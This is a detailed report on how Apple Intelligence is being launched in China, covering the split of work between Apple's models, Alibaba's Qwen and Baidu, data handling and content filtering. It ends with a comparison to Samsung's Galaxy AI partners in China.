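The last date comes from 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (2026), which based it on Apple's usual habits. Apple has promised only December. As of 8 December, iOS 27.3 was almost finished but not yet out, so ordinary iPhone users in China were still waiting.

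Hüber had thought Apple might add Siri AI during the test period, but it did not. The features 快科技 lists for the release candidate are the ones Apple announced in October, which do not include Siri AI.

### iPad, Mac and Vision Pro

Apple has given no date for its other devices, saying only that they would get Apple Intelligence in China once it had the necessary approvals. Alibaba's October statement covers only iOS.

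Both companies had seemed to be planning a broader release. Alibaba's list in July included the systems for the iPad, the Mac and the Vision Pro headset. According to 极果, Bloomberg had expected the first release to cover the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Apple's deleted guide was for the Mac, and 每经网 reported in a headline on 8 August that Qwen had gone live on the Mac.

The most likely explanation is that the July registration covered only phones. ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* had already warned that this left the timing for other devices unclear. Apple's wording in October supports this explanation and weakens the idea that the Mac could launch first because it needed fewer permits. If Apple has to register each kind of device separately, someone in China with an iPhone and a Mac could have Apple Intelligence on one for months before the other.

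## Which model handles which request

On a Chinese iPhone, Apple's own models handle built-in tasks, such as summarising notifications and correcting text. Qwen runs on Alibaba's servers and answers the requests users agree to send there, while Baidu supplies image search. Neither Apple nor Alibaba has published a complete list of which model does what, so some of the entries below come from the beta or from inference.

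| Task | What handles it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting, rewriting and summarising text in Writing Tools | Apple's model, on the phone | Apple's model: stated by Apple. On the phone: inferred |
| Summaries of notifications, emails and calls | Apple's model, on the phone | Inferred |
| Clean Up, photo search and Genmoji | Apple's models, on the phone | Inferred |
| Simple questions and commands to Siri | Siri itself | Seen in the beta |
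| Harder questions to Siri, including about photos and documents | Qwen | Stated by both companies |
| Compose in Writing Tools | Qwen | Stated by both companies |
| Pictures made with Compose | An Alibaba model, perhaps Tongyi Wanxiang | Pictures: seen in the beta. Wanxiang: inferred |
| Ask, in Visual Intelligence | Qwen | Stated by Apple, seen in the beta |
| Translate, in Visual Intelligence | Apple's software | Inferred |
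| Search, in Visual Intelligence | Baidu, by default | Seen in the beta |
| Shopping, parcels and travel plans | The separate Qwen app | Seen in the beta |

Apple has said that its own generative models power the system as a whole, but it has not said that all of them run on the phone in China. The best evidence that they do is text in the fifth beta of iOS 27, which TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) described in August. According to the text, the phone would process requests itself and would not send them to Apple or to the local company that provided a required "security mechanism". Apple could have changed this plan before November. The text can't have been about Qwen, because requests to Qwen leave the phone.

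Wanxiang's place in the table is a guess, but it would explain why the network permits include this image generator even though the Chinese release lacks Image Playground.

### Qwen in ChatGPT's place

Apple seems to have given Qwen the role that ChatGPT has abroad, without redesigning the system around it. The Mac guide that Apple published and deleted in August called Qwen an "extension", the term Apple also uses for ChatGPT. According to 每经网, the guide disappeared on 9 August and the page went back to its earlier version, which explained how to use ChatGPT. The commentator 王智远 (2026) pointed out in *苹果选择千问，阿里AI拿到大结果* that the names also match, with "Compose with Qwen" in China and "Compose with ChatGPT" elsewhere.

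According to the deleted guide, Siri could use Qwen to give deeper answers to some requests, for example by analysing photos and documents. Writing Tools could use it to create text or images from a description, as ifanr reported at the time. The guide did not mention Visual Intelligence, which Apple added to the list of features using Qwen when it announced the iPhone version.

Siri can also open the separate Qwen app for tasks such as sending a parcel. Apple designs the window in which Siri shows Qwen's answers, but Alibaba controls everything the user sees in its app.

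### What fits on a phone

Model size explains much of this division. Apple describes AFM 3 Core, the basic on-device model of its 2026 generation, as a dense model with 3 billion parameters. A dense model uses every parameter for each fragment of text it writes, so all of them have to be in the phone's working memory. The memory they need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

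| Bits per parameter | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 billion × 16 ÷ 8 | 6 GB |
| 4 | 3 billion × 4 ÷ 8 | 1.5 GB |
| 2 | 3 billion × 2 ÷ 8 | 0.75 GB |

At 16 bits the model would take three quarters of an iPhone 15 Pro's 8 GB, and at 2 bits less than a tenth.

Apple used 2 bits per parameter for the previous generation, according to its technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). The model needed somewhat more than 0.75 GB because it stored its table of word fragments at 4 bits, had a separate part with 300 million parameters for processing images, and stored intermediate results for the text it was processing. Apple says it compressed the new models "substantially" but has not published the number of bits for AFM 3 Core.

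Two bits can represent only four values. In the 2025 model these were −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, each multiplied by a scale learned for each group of parameters. If the scale is 0.2, the available values are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. A parameter of 0.137 then becomes 0.1, which is off by more than a quarter. Rounding every parameter this coarsely would badly damage a finished model.

Apple avoided most of the loss of quality by rounding the model's parameters during training, a method called quantization-aware training. At each step, the software computes the model's answer from the rounded parameters, then uses the errors in that answer to adjust the precise parameters, which it also stores. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves its rounded value the same, which would normally make the calculated adjustment zero. The software therefore calculates adjustments as if the rounding had not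 happened. Over many steps, the model learns to work well with rounded values. Apple then added small sets of extra parameters, called adapters, to recover some of the quality that was still missing.

The larger on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters. Even at 2 bits per parameter, it would take 5 GB, too much to keep in a phone's working memory alongside everything else. Apple therefore keeps the whole model in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos and apps, and loads only the parts that a request needs. Those parts have 1 to 4 billion parameters, which would take 0.25 to 1 GB of working memory at 2 bits each.

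Many large models on servers use a similar idea, called a mixture of experts. They contain many specialised blocks, or "experts", and choose a few of them for each fragment of text. A phone can't do that from flash storage because copying the blocks into working memory takes too long. In Apple's design, a small part of the model reads the request and picks a set of experts, which the model changes only occasionally as it writes. The model also has shared experts that stay in memory throughout, which further reduces copying.

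Compression does not give a small model the knowledge of a large one. Apple wrote that its 2025 on-device model was "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge", and recommended it for tasks such as summarising, short dialogue and picking names out of a text. The user's text supplies most of the facts in these tasks, whereas answering a question about history or medicine depends on facts stored in the model.

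According to 王智远, Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token, about 32 times as many as AFM 3 Core. At 2 bits per parameter, the whole model would take up 600 GB. Neither company has said that iPhone requests go to this flagship, and Alibaba may well use smaller, cheaper models for most of them.

The size of the Chinese on-device model is not public. The Chinese version runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, where the model has to share 8 GB of memory with everything else on the phone, so a size of about 3 billion parameters is plausible. Apple has also not disclosed whether newer iPhones in China get a counterpart of the 20-billion-parameter model.

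### The model Apple trained for China

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for the Chinese market, citing three unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said Apple had developed the model in partnership with Alibaba and trained it with Alibaba's support. Neither company responded to requests for comment, according to AsiaOne's republished copy of the report.

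Reuters was only partly right to present this as a departure from Apple's earlier plan to rely on other companies' models in China, because Bloomberg had reported in February 2025 that Apple's own models would run on Chinese phones. The news was that Apple had a model made for China and that Alibaba had helped train it. Reuters also wrote that Apple would be the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer its own AI model in China. Samsung's Galaxy AI was on the same list of registrations, so that is true only if Samsung's service relies on other companies' models.

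In the article, Reuters wrote that it was unclear what the model would do alongside the Chinese companies' models, or how they worked together. Much of this has since become clear from the October announcement and the beta. Reuters also did not say where the model came from, including whether Apple had built it from Qwen.

APPSO (2026), in *国行iPhone用上AI不远了，揭秘苹果如何打造“中国特供”模型*, picked up this gap the next day. It observed that a company can call a model its own without having trained it from nothing, and that Apple had just made its third-generation models with help from Google. Alibaba's support could have taken several forms, which differ a good deal in how much of Qwen would end up in the result:

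1. Apple may have taken the parameters of an open-weight Qwen model and trained them further. The Chinese model would then be a direct descendant of Qwen.
2. Apple may have trained its own model to imitate Qwen's answers in Chinese, a technique called distillation. The model would have Apple's design but some of Qwen's knowledge and habits.
3. Alibaba may have supplied only Chinese text, computing power, safety training or testing. The model would then contain little or nothing of Qwen.

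Direct descent looks the least likely. ifanr's sources said in October that the models on Chinese phones were Apple Foundation Models adapted for the mainland. Apple's 2025 model also has an unusual design, in which the last 37.5% of the layers save memory by reusing the key-value cache of earlier layers instead of making their own. An ordinary model's parameters would not fit that design without a lot of reworking, though Apple has not said whether AFM 3 Core keeps it.

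Distillation would fit more easily because Apple already uses it. For the last tenth of the 2025 on-device model's main training, Apple trained the model to imitate a larger Apple model. Using Qwen as the teacher for Chinese would be a modest technical change. But there is no direct evidence that Apple did this, and Alibaba may have given only the more limited kinds of help.

If the Chinese model does come from the third generation, it may also contain some of Google's work. Apple says all the models in that generation shared "a common initial foundation" before it specialised them. The software on a Chinese iPhone could therefore combine work from Alibaba and from Google, whose services China blocks.

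### Three requests from tap to answer

Suppose thirty messages about dinner arrive in a family group chat. The phone passes their text to Apple's on-device model, which reads all of it and then writes a short summary, one fragment at a time: "Dinner is now at seven, and someone needs to bring fruit." Reading is much of the work because the messages are much longer than the summary. The 2025 model could skip the last 37.5% of its layers while reading, which shortened the wait for the first word by about the same proportion.

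The phone summarises emails and notifications without a permission request, because it apparently sends nothing to Alibaba. This is a fairly safe inference. Apple put Qwen in Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence, and TechNode lists the summaries separately. Sending every private message to an outside company to be summarised would also contradict both the August test version and Alibaba's statement that the phone asks first.

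The second request comes from a user who does not eat seafood and is looking at an English menu in a restaurant. The user holds down the camera button, points the phone at the menu and taps Ask. If Qwen is on, the user types the question, and the phone asks for permission to send it. The picture and the question then go to Alibaba's servers, where a Qwen model that can read images picks out the dishes without seafood. The answer appears on the Visual Intelligence screen.

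Of the other two buttons, Translate would turn the menu into Chinese, probably with Apple's own software, but the user would still have to look for prawns in the translation. Search would send the picture to Baidu to find similar images, which doesn't suit this question. A user who hasn't turned on Qwen presumably can't use Ask, but Translate and Search should still work.

In the third request, an employee wants to tell a manager that this month's targets are impossible. The request can take two routes, depending on which button she taps. If she opens Writing Tools in Mail, taps Compose with Qwen and types her complaint as an instruction, the complaint goes to Alibaba. Qwen writes a tactful email, and the phone puts the draft into the message.

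She could also type the blunt version into the email, select it and ask for a friendlier tone. Apple's model then rewrites it, probably without the text leaving the phone. The result may be less polished, since the model is small and can only rephrase what she has written. She can use both companies' models on the same email by having Qwen write the draft and then asking Writing Tools to check the spelling.

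### What Baidu does

Baidu's confirmed role in the beta is image search in Visual Intelligence, which is much smaller than the role unnamed sources described. Finding existing pictures does not require a generative model, which is consistent with the network permits not listing a Baidu registration number.

The unnamed source who spoke to National Business Daily in July also expected Baidu to help upgrade Siri, but DoNews does not mention Baidu when describing Siri in the beta. Siri could be using Baidu without labeling it, for instance to get web results for an ordinary answer. Apple may also be saving Baidu's part for a later update, or it may have given the work to Alibaba after July.

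### Does Private Cloud Compute operate in China?

Apple has not announced that Private Cloud Compute, its own server system for heavier requests, operates in mainland China. APPSO noted in August that it was not publicly known where the Chinese server models would run or whether they would use the same privacy design. Bloomberg had reported in early 2025 that Apple might use a state-affiliated company in Guizhou for this work. Neither company's October statement, as reported, mentions such an arrangement.

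The August code is one reason to think that the system is not part of the first Chinese release. If the phone processes requests itself and sends nothing to Apple, it doesn't need Apple's servers. The missing features are another reason. Outside China, Apple's image model for servers, ADM 3 Cloud, powers the new Image Playground, the newer Genmoji and some photo editing. The Chinese release has none of these, and it lacks Siri AI, which also uses Apple's server models.

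The missing features are not conclusive, because they all come from Apple's June 2026 presentation, and Apple may have left out everything it presented then for some other reason. Still, few if any features in the Chinese release clearly need Apple's servers.

| Work for Apple's servers abroad | What users get in China |
|---|---|
| Siri AI's harder requests | The older Siri, with Qwen as an option |
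| The new Image Playground | No such app, but Compose with Qwen makes pictures |
| The newer Genmoji | Apparently the original Genmoji |
| Spatial Reframing, a photo-editing tool | Clean Up, but not this tool |
| Writing tasks too heavy for the phone | Not public |

The last row matters most in daily use. DoNews says that Writing Tools can summarise an industry report of several thousand characters. If a much longer document is too much for the on-device model, the phone could process it in pieces, refuse, suggest Qwen, or send it to a server that Apple has not disclosed. Anyone with the beta could turn off the phone's connection and try again, which could help show whether a server is involved, but DoNews did not report such a test. The heat that the tester noticed is weak evidence that the phone does the work itself.

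Doing without the server models lowers quality. When Apple's own graders compared the new models with those of 2025, they preferred AFM 3 Core's text answers on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. For the main server model, the figures were 64.7% and 8.7%. A Chinese user without Private Cloud Compute would get none of that much larger improvement from Apple. Qwen can make up for this when a request suits one of the three places where it's available, but it can't summarise notifications or search someone's messages.

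Qwen almost certainly does not run inside Private Cloud Compute. Saleem (2026), in *Apple Intelligence Turns To Alibaba's Qwen In China*, guessed in July that Apple would keep the system for its own models. Alibaba's October statement gives a better reason to think so. Alibaba promised not to train its models on users' requests, which it would need to promise only if it could otherwise access them. Private Cloud Compute is designed to prevent anyone, including Apple, from accessing those requests.

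### Is Qwen the "primary" model?

A user who never turns Qwen on loses only Compose, the Ask button and Siri's deeper answers. Wang Xiaojie, the university AI expert whom Xinhua quoted, called Qwen the "primary system-level AI backbone" of Apple's products in China, but that seems too strong for a model that users can leave off.

In August, when the Mac guide appeared, 朱's *苹果终于把千问接进Siri* described Qwen as one of the outside models behind the Chinese version, with Apple's on-device models underneath. That description was closer to correct, and it fits Apple's own wording in October.

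Wang's description is more reasonable if "primary" means the most capable. Qwen probably gets the hardest questions, and it is the only outside model that visibly writes answers in the beta. There are no figures on how often people use it. Apple's models probably handle far more requests because summaries appear automatically, but a user may value one good answer from Qwen more than many summaries.

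The description would also be much more accurate if Apple had built its Chinese model from Qwen. Every summary and correction would then depend on Alibaba's work, even on a phone where the user had never turned Qwen on.

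## What data reaches Alibaba and how answers are filtered

Alibaba receives the questions, documents and photos that a user agrees to send to Qwen, along with a sign-in that lets it recognise the same user next time. It has promised not to train its models on this material. The promise, as reported, does not cover storage, and there is good reason to think Alibaba stores at least some of it.

### What the user agrees to

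Even after a user turns on Qwen, the phone asks for permission before sending it anything, including requests made to Siri, according to Alibaba's statement of 31 October in 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴：千问将进入iPhone的Siri和写作工具，用户数据不用于训练* (2026).

ifanr tried this on the first test version by asking Siri to plan four days in Jiuzhaigou, a nature reserve in Sichuan. Siri could not do it alone, so it asked whether to use Qwen and mentioned that this required a login. When the tester agreed, an itinerary appeared after seven or eight seconds. If the user refuses, Siri simply gives up, without offering a weaker answer from Apple's own model. That puts some pressure on people to agree.

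The permission can also cover other people's information, such as a friend's face in a photo or an employer's figures in a presentation. ifanr found that Writing Tools worked in WeChat and in the office apps Feishu and DingTalk. Someone who uses Compose with Qwen in Feishu would presumably be sending work material to Alibaba, a competitor of Feishu's owner, ByteDance.

Alibaba's promises do not cover pictures that users send to other services. The Search button in Visual Intelligence uses Baidu by default, and ifanr also found Guitar Wiz, a little-known guitar-chord app, among the available search services. Whichever service the user chooses presumably receives the picture under its own terms.

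Live Translation and Clean Up send nothing to Alibaba because they run on the phone. ifanr's tester had to download about 2 GB for each language before translating, which is consistent with on-device processing. ifanr reported in October that Apple says it neither stores nor has access to users' personal data for these on-device features.

### Why there is no anonymous option

Users can sign in with a Qwen account or through Apple. If they sign in through Apple, they can turn on Hide My Email, which gives Alibaba a random forwarding address instead of their real one.

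This hides the user's name but does not make the user anonymous. Apple's sign-in service gives a developer a fixed identifier for each user, so Alibaba could still tell that a question about a rash and a later one about an employment contract came from the same person. The contract might include the user's name, which would let Alibaba connect both questions to a named person.

A Qwen account probably reveals more. If its owner registered with a Chinese mobile number, the number can be traced to a real person, because Chinese phone companies must check their customers' identities. Alibaba might also be able to link the account to that person's Taobao shopping. Neither company's statement, as reported, addresses this.

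The Apple option may be a late improvement. When Apple briefly published its Mac guide in August, Baptista reported for Reuters, without mentioning an alternative, that users had to sign in to a Qwen account.

It is also unclear what technical information goes with a request. Outside China, Apple hides the user's IP address from OpenAI but passes on an approximate location. It may do the same for Qwen, but the October statements, as reported, do not mention IP addresses. Apple left mainland China out in 2021 when it introduced Private Relay, which hides IP addresses from websites, and this is a reason not to assume that it hides Chinese users' addresses from Qwen.

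### Siri requests in the Qwen app

People who sign in with a Qwen account can see their past requests in the Qwen app, according to ifanr's October article. DoNews' *苹果推送iOS 27.3开发者版，国行Siri接入通义千问* (2026) adds that questions and created content appear there in real time, and users can copy them, save them or have them read aloud. An AI model wrote the DoNews brief, so these added details need better support, but ifanr's report does not depend on it.

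This history almost certainly means that Alibaba stores requests and answers on its servers. The phone could in principle copy them directly to the Qwen app on the same device, but a history stored only there would not appear when the user signed in on another phone. A tester could check by signing in on a second phone and looking for questions asked through Siri on the first.

Several practical questions remain open:

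- how long Alibaba keeps the history, and whether it includes the photos and documents
- whether deleting an entry in the app also deletes the copy on the server
- whether Alibaba keeps a similar record for people who sign in through Apple

China's Interim Measures forbid an AI provider from *illegally* keeping prompts that identify a user, and require it to handle deletion requests. A history that users can see and want is probably legal. But through it, anyone who can open the Qwen app on a shared phone or tablet can read what the owner asked Siri.

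Siri can also hand the user over to Alibaba's own Qwen app. The conversation then continues outside Apple's interface, and the app's ordinary terms probably apply. According to DoNews, the app can use services including Taobao, the courier SF Express, and the bike-sharing and ride service Hello (哈啰). More companies then receive data, because a courier, for example, needs names and addresses.

### The promise not to train

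Alibaba's October promise, as Xinhua and other outlets reported it, covers only model training. Apple's August guide seems to have gone slightly further by barring Alibaba from using submitted material to train *or improve* its models, according to MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* (2026).

The extra word could matter because Alibaba could improve the product without training a model on anyone's text. Its staff could, for example, read a sample of bad answers to find out what went wrong, or try real questions on two versions of Qwen to see which did better. The October wording, as reported, would allow this, though the journalists may have shortened it.

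In the guide, Apple also describes the promise as a restriction on its partner, which suggests that it is part of Alibaba's contract with Apple. If so, Apple could enforce it. Users can't check whether Alibaba keeps the promise, because one person's questions leave no recognisable trace in a model trained on millions of others. They have to trust both companies, without the outside checks that Apple allows for Private Cloud Compute.

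Alibaba has some reason to keep its word. Its own app already gives it plenty of conversations to learn from, and breaking its word would risk its partnership with Apple for a modest amount of extra data.

### How the terms compare with ChatGPT's

Apple's terms for ChatGPT depend on whether the user has signed in. The Qwen column below combines Alibaba's October statement with reports from testers and journalists.

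| | ChatGPT, not signed in | ChatGPT, signed in | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off until the user turns it on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Siri asks before sending a question | Yes, but users of the older Siri can turn this off | Same | Yes; unclear whether users can turn it off |
| Account | None | ChatGPT account | Qwen account or Apple sign-in |
| IP address | Hidden | Hidden | Not stated |
| Storage | Only if the law requires it | Allowed | Not stated, but a history appears in the Qwen app |
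| Training | Forbidden | Possible, depending on settings | Alibaba promises not to |

As MacRumors wrote, the Qwen setup "closely mirrors" the one for ChatGPT in its features and in letting users opt in, but its account requirements differ. Users can ask ChatGPT a question without giving OpenAI anything tied to an Apple Account, but they have to sign in before using Qwen.

For signed-in users, Alibaba's promise on training is better than OpenAI's terms because it rules out training for every kind of account. ChatGPT is the better choice for users who care most about staying unidentified, but Qwen may be better for signed-in users who mainly want to keep their personal text out of future models.

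Apple also records the number and approximate size of ChatGPT requests, to run the service and prevent fraud. It presumably needs similar figures for Qwen.

### What the Chinese authorities can demand

Alibaba's promise to limit its own use of the data doesn't restrict what the Chinese state may ask for. The state's most direct power to demand data comes from Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law. Under that article, the police and state security agencies can obtain data they need to protect national security or investigate crimes, and companies must cooperate. The agencies must follow "strict" approval procedures, but the article does not require a court order.

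Other laws add to this:

- **The Cybersecurity Law** obliges network operators to give the same agencies technical help, and to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs record activity on the network and need not contain the text of a request.
- **The National Intelligence Law** of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work and keep secret what they know of it. Alibaba might therefore be unable to tell Apple or the user about a demand.
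- **The Interim Measures** oblige an AI provider to keep records when it finds someone using the service for illegal activity, and to report this to the authorities. The provider must also supply technical and data support when regulators inspect it.

The last of these does not depend on anyone asking for a particular person's data. Some categories of forbidden content are vague, so a user can't be sure which questions Alibaba would treat as illegal activity and which it would just decline to answer.

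Whether Alibaba stores users' questions matters more than whether it trains on them, because it can't hand over questions it no longer has. Encryption can protect a request on its way to the server, but the server must decrypt it for Qwen to answer.

OpenAI must also obey legal demands, and its duty not to store requests has an exception for them. But American companies can fight a demand in an independent court, and often do, while a Chinese company has much less chance of resisting China's security services.

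### The iCloud precedent

Apple has already accepted a Chinese operator for its users' data. In 2018 it moved mainland users' iCloud accounts to GCBD, the state-affiliated company in Guizhou. GCBD still ran the service in February 2025, when Bloomberg described Apple's AI plans for China. Apple also began storing the encryption keys for those accounts in China, where the authorities could demand them under Chinese law. Apple said it controlled the keys itself and had created no back doors.

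iCloud involves far more data. It can hold years of photos and whole phone backups, which the phone uploads automatically, whereas Alibaba gets only what a user decides to send. But Apple could at least claim to stand between GCBD and the contents of an iCloud account. It can't do that with Qwen, because Alibaba has to see the contents to provide the service.

The move also shows how Apple tends to settle such conflicts. Apple accepted local control to keep the service in China, and offered users technical limits on what the operator could do. The Qwen arrangement follows the same pattern, with a permission prompt and a ban on training as the limits.

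### The critics and the companies' reply

Before anyone could try the arrangement, critics doubted that it would protect users' privacy. Lovejoy argued in August, in *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China*, that Chinese law allowed only Chinese models, probably so the government could monitor their use, and that Apple's usual protections were therefore unlikely to apply.

Parts of Lovejoy's argument are wrong. The law does not ban foreign models, and he offered no evidence of monitoring. He also compared Qwen with the servers that run Siri AI, but Siri AI is not in the Chinese release. ChatGPT is the fairer comparison, and it also lacks the protections of Private Cloud Compute. But he was right to see the compulsory login as a bad sign, because it is the clearest way Qwen users have less privacy than ChatGPT users.

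John Moolenaar argued in Congress that Chinese law can force Alibaba to hand over customer data. The laws do give officials that power, but they don't show how often officials use it. The White House separately alleged that Alibaba had given customer data to the Chinese authorities and armed forces, which Alibaba flatly denied.

The two companies have replied mostly by pointing to the user's control. Alibaba says people decide when to use Qwen and what to share, and Apple says it can't see the data its on-device features process. These protect against careless data collection, but in their October statements, as reported, neither company explains what would happen if officials asked for a user's history.

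### Where filtering can take place

Chinese rules make a provider responsible for whatever its model generates, so both Apple and Alibaba need a way to block forbidden answers. They can do this in several places.

| Place | How it works | Main drawback | Evidence in the Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer removes forbidden material from the training data and teaches the model to refuse certain requests | Changing it requires a new version of the model | Apple trained a model for China |
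| Separate filter on the phone | Software checks the request or answer, for example against a list of keywords | A simple list can't judge context, and it goes out of date when the phone is offline | The 2025 national standard describes one, and text in an August test version mentioned a local company's "security mechanism" |
| Alibaba's servers | Software checks what goes into Qwen and what comes out | It covers only requests to Qwen | Inferred from Alibaba's legal duties |

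The Standard's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibabas support*, a copy of the Reuters report, noted that a model of its own would give Apple more control over how its AI behaved in China. That would include control over what the model refuses. However, a keyword list is much easier to change quickly than behavior set by training alone, and Apple reportedly needs the government's approval for updates to its models, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*.

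The "security mechanism" in the August text appears to have developed from the Alibaba checking software that Bloomberg described in February 2025. The phone was to send no requests to the mechanism's supplier. If the finished version works the same way, a Chinese company can supply the filter without seeing what it blocks.

If a student asks Writing Tools to correct the spelling in an essay about a forbidden political subject, Apple's model might refuse because of its training. Or it might correct the essay, and the filter might then find a listed word and withhold the result. A simple keyword filter could do this even if the essay argued for the official view. Either way, the request would stay on the phone, except perhaps for an entry in the safety log that the 2025 standard calls for.

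If the student instead asks Compose with Qwen to write a paragraph on the same subject, Alibaba receives the request before its servers can refuse it. The student may see much the same refusal as before, but Alibaba now knows which account sent the request and may have to keep a record of it.

Filtering on the phone can also be hard to notice. If a message in a group chat contains a listed word, the phone might show the original messages without a summary, and the user could easily mistake this for a fault. A phone bought in mainland China keeps the mainland version abroad, so its on-device filter presumably still works there.

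### Testing the filter

The early hands-on reports tell us little about censorship. ifanr tried everyday tasks, including the trip to Jiuzhaigou and a friendlier version of a message chasing late work. DoNews described a similar test by APPSO. Neither report mentions a politically sensitive question.

ifanr did notice that the itinerary Siri obtained from Qwen was much thinner than the one the Qwen app gives when asked directly. Apple may be using a smaller Qwen model or asking for shorter answers. Whatever the reason, the two do not behave identically, so a test of the Qwen app would not reliably show what Qwen refuses inside Siri.

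A proper test would put the same questions to Siri with Qwen, to Compose and to the Qwen app. It would have Apple's model correct texts on the same subjects while the phone was offline, to rule out a filter on a server. It would also need harmless questions about sensitive subjects, because the national standard's test method allows a model to refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer.

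The number of questions also matters. If a model wrongly refused 5% of harmless questions, a tester who asked only 12 would see no refusals about 54% of the time (0.95¹²). With 300 questions, the number the standard uses, the tester would expect about 15 refusals.

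## How Samsung's arrangement in China compares

Samsung has sold phones with generative AI features in China since January 2024, almost three years before Apple's planned release. Like Apple, Samsung needs Chinese AI companies there, because China blocks the Google services it relies on elsewhere. Its reported partners in 2026 are Baidu, for AI that runs on servers, and ModelBest (面壁智能), a Beijing company that makes small models for phones and cars.

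### What Galaxy AI does in China

Samsung calls its phones' AI features Galaxy AI, or 盖乐世 AI in China. Its promotional articles for Chinese customers describe many features but name no AI supplier. One of them, 中华网's *推动AI功能普及 三星Galaxy手机全面赋能用户工作与生活* (2026), describes a meeting tool that summarises a recording and marks who spoke, and a photo editor that can move or delete objects or put a birthday hat on a pet. It also describes how Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant, answers questions about several documents at once and can book a taxi through another app.

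Bixby booking a taxi goes further than the first Chinese version of Apple Intelligence, in which Siri opens the Qwen app and the user finishes the task there. But the example comes from advertising, which includes no test of how often Bixby succeeds.

The suppliers' names come from press reports. IT之家's *三星“盖乐世AI”通过大模型服务备案* (2026) repeats a report in the newspaper 科创板日报 that Baidu's cloud unit is Samsung's partner, with details from unnamed people. 郝鑫's trade column *大模型上手机，三星为何选中面壁智能？* (2026) gives the fullest account of ModelBest's part and describes two of the company's MiniCPM models.

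| Reported model | Features |
|---|---|
| MiniCPM text model, 1.2 billion parameters, on the phone | Voice replies, summaries of calls and recordings, suggested text messages, health advice, daily briefing |
| MiniCPM text and image model, 1.6 billion parameters, on the phone | Photo search by description, image descriptions, Circle to Search |
| Baidu's Ernie | Circle to Search, notes, Bixby's document analysis and AI search |
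| Not public | Photo editing, live translation |

One account credits Baidu with Circle to Search, which looks up whatever the user circles on the screen, and another credits MiniCPM. The simplest explanation is that MiniCPM recognises the object and Baidu searches the web for it. The two accounts may also describe different phones, since Baidu's work began with older ones.

郝鑫 praises ModelBest throughout and makes at least one arithmetic error, claiming that 4 GB of memory could hold a BF16 model with about 4 billion parameters, which would need 8 GB. The list of features is specific enough to take seriously, but Samsung has not confirmed it. About a week earlier, Cheng wrote in *ModelBest’s on-device AI model is coming to Samsung smartphones* that ModelBest's precise role was still undisclosed.

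Together the two MiniCPM models have 2.8 billion parameters, close to the 3 billion of Apple's basic on-device model. At 4 bits per parameter, they would need about 0.6 GB and 0.8 GB of memory, and the phone does not have to load both at once. Samsung has not disclosed how many bits it uses.

ModelBest argues that small models are catching up quickly. According to its "densing law", the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. At that rate, a model could match one from 14 months earlier with a sixteenth of the parameters. Cheng found some support for this in later releases, but the law describes the best open models and does not show how well Samsung's two models perform.

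The first phones with MiniCPM were the Galaxy Z Fold8 and Z Fold8 Ultra, which Samsung unveiled in London on 22 July 2026. 凤凰网科技's *面壁智能端侧大模型首入三星旗舰产品线 Galaxy Z Fold8系列首搭* (2026) reported that the models run entirely on the phone, and called this the first time a Chinese on-device model had entered a leading international maker's global flagship line. Samsung sells the Fold8 worldwide, but 郝鑫 connects MiniCPM with the Chinese version of Galaxy AI, so a Fold8 bought in London presumably does not use it.

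### Earlier partners

Samsung started with Baidu, whose Ernie model handled Circle to Search on the Galaxy S24, launched in January 2024, and helped users translate and summarise text and transcribe speech, according to Deng's *Samsung to integrate Baidu's AI model into new Galaxy S24 handsets*. Outside China, Google's Gemini provided the equivalent features.

That July, Samsung added ByteDance's Doubao models to the Z Fold6 and Z Flip6 to improve its assistant, as Pandaily's *New Samsung Galaxy Z Series Products Integrate the Doubao Large Model* reported. When the Galaxy S25 reached China in February 2025, Samsung's president for Greater China referred only to "leading Chinese partners" (肖, 2025). It is unclear whether ByteDance still supplies Samsung.

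### What Samsung registered

Samsung's entry in the CAC's list of July 2026 does not mention Baidu or ModelBest, so it cannot settle whose model Samsung registered.

智东西's *手机、座舱、具身，中国最大端侧独角兽低调交出高分卷* (2026) reported that MiniCPM provided the on-device part of the registered service. MiniCPM fits a list of on-device services better than Baidu's cloud models do, although ModelBest and Baidu could both have contributed. The article, which is favourable to ModelBest, also called it the only AI model company to supply an on-device model for the registrations. That is doubtful because ZTE's entry has ByteDance's Doubao in its name, though it could be true if Doubao runs on servers.

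On the day of the notice, Yicai's *面壁智能与三星达成合作，MiniCPM系列端侧模型将搭载于三星手机上市* (2026) relayed a report that MiniCPM would appear on several of Samsung's flagship phones. The registration therefore seems to have come with a new set of models and may not describe the AI Samsung had been offering in China since 2024.

### The two companies side by side

| | Apple | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Known partners in 2026 | Alibaba and Baidu | Baidu and ModelBest |
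| Main model on the phone | Apple's own, trained with Alibaba's help | Apparently borrowed from ModelBest |
| First AI features in China | Planned for December 2026, 26 months after the American launch | January 2024, within weeks of the international launch |
| Choice of assistant | Siri, with Qwen as an option | Bixby, with partners' models built in |
| Position in China | One of the largest phone sellers | Very small |

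Baidu does much the same job for both companies, replacing the image search that Google provides abroad. They differ more in the model that runs on the phone. Apple kept its own, while Samsung seems to have used another company's. Using an outside model makes it easier to change suppliers, and Samsung has announced three in less than three years. Apple would find it fairly easy to replace Qwen, which is a separate component, but harder to replace a model built into every summary and correction.

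Samsung's new foldables went on sale in China on 7 August, the same date 钟 (2026) gave in *三星Galaxy Unpacked 2026* for their worldwide release.

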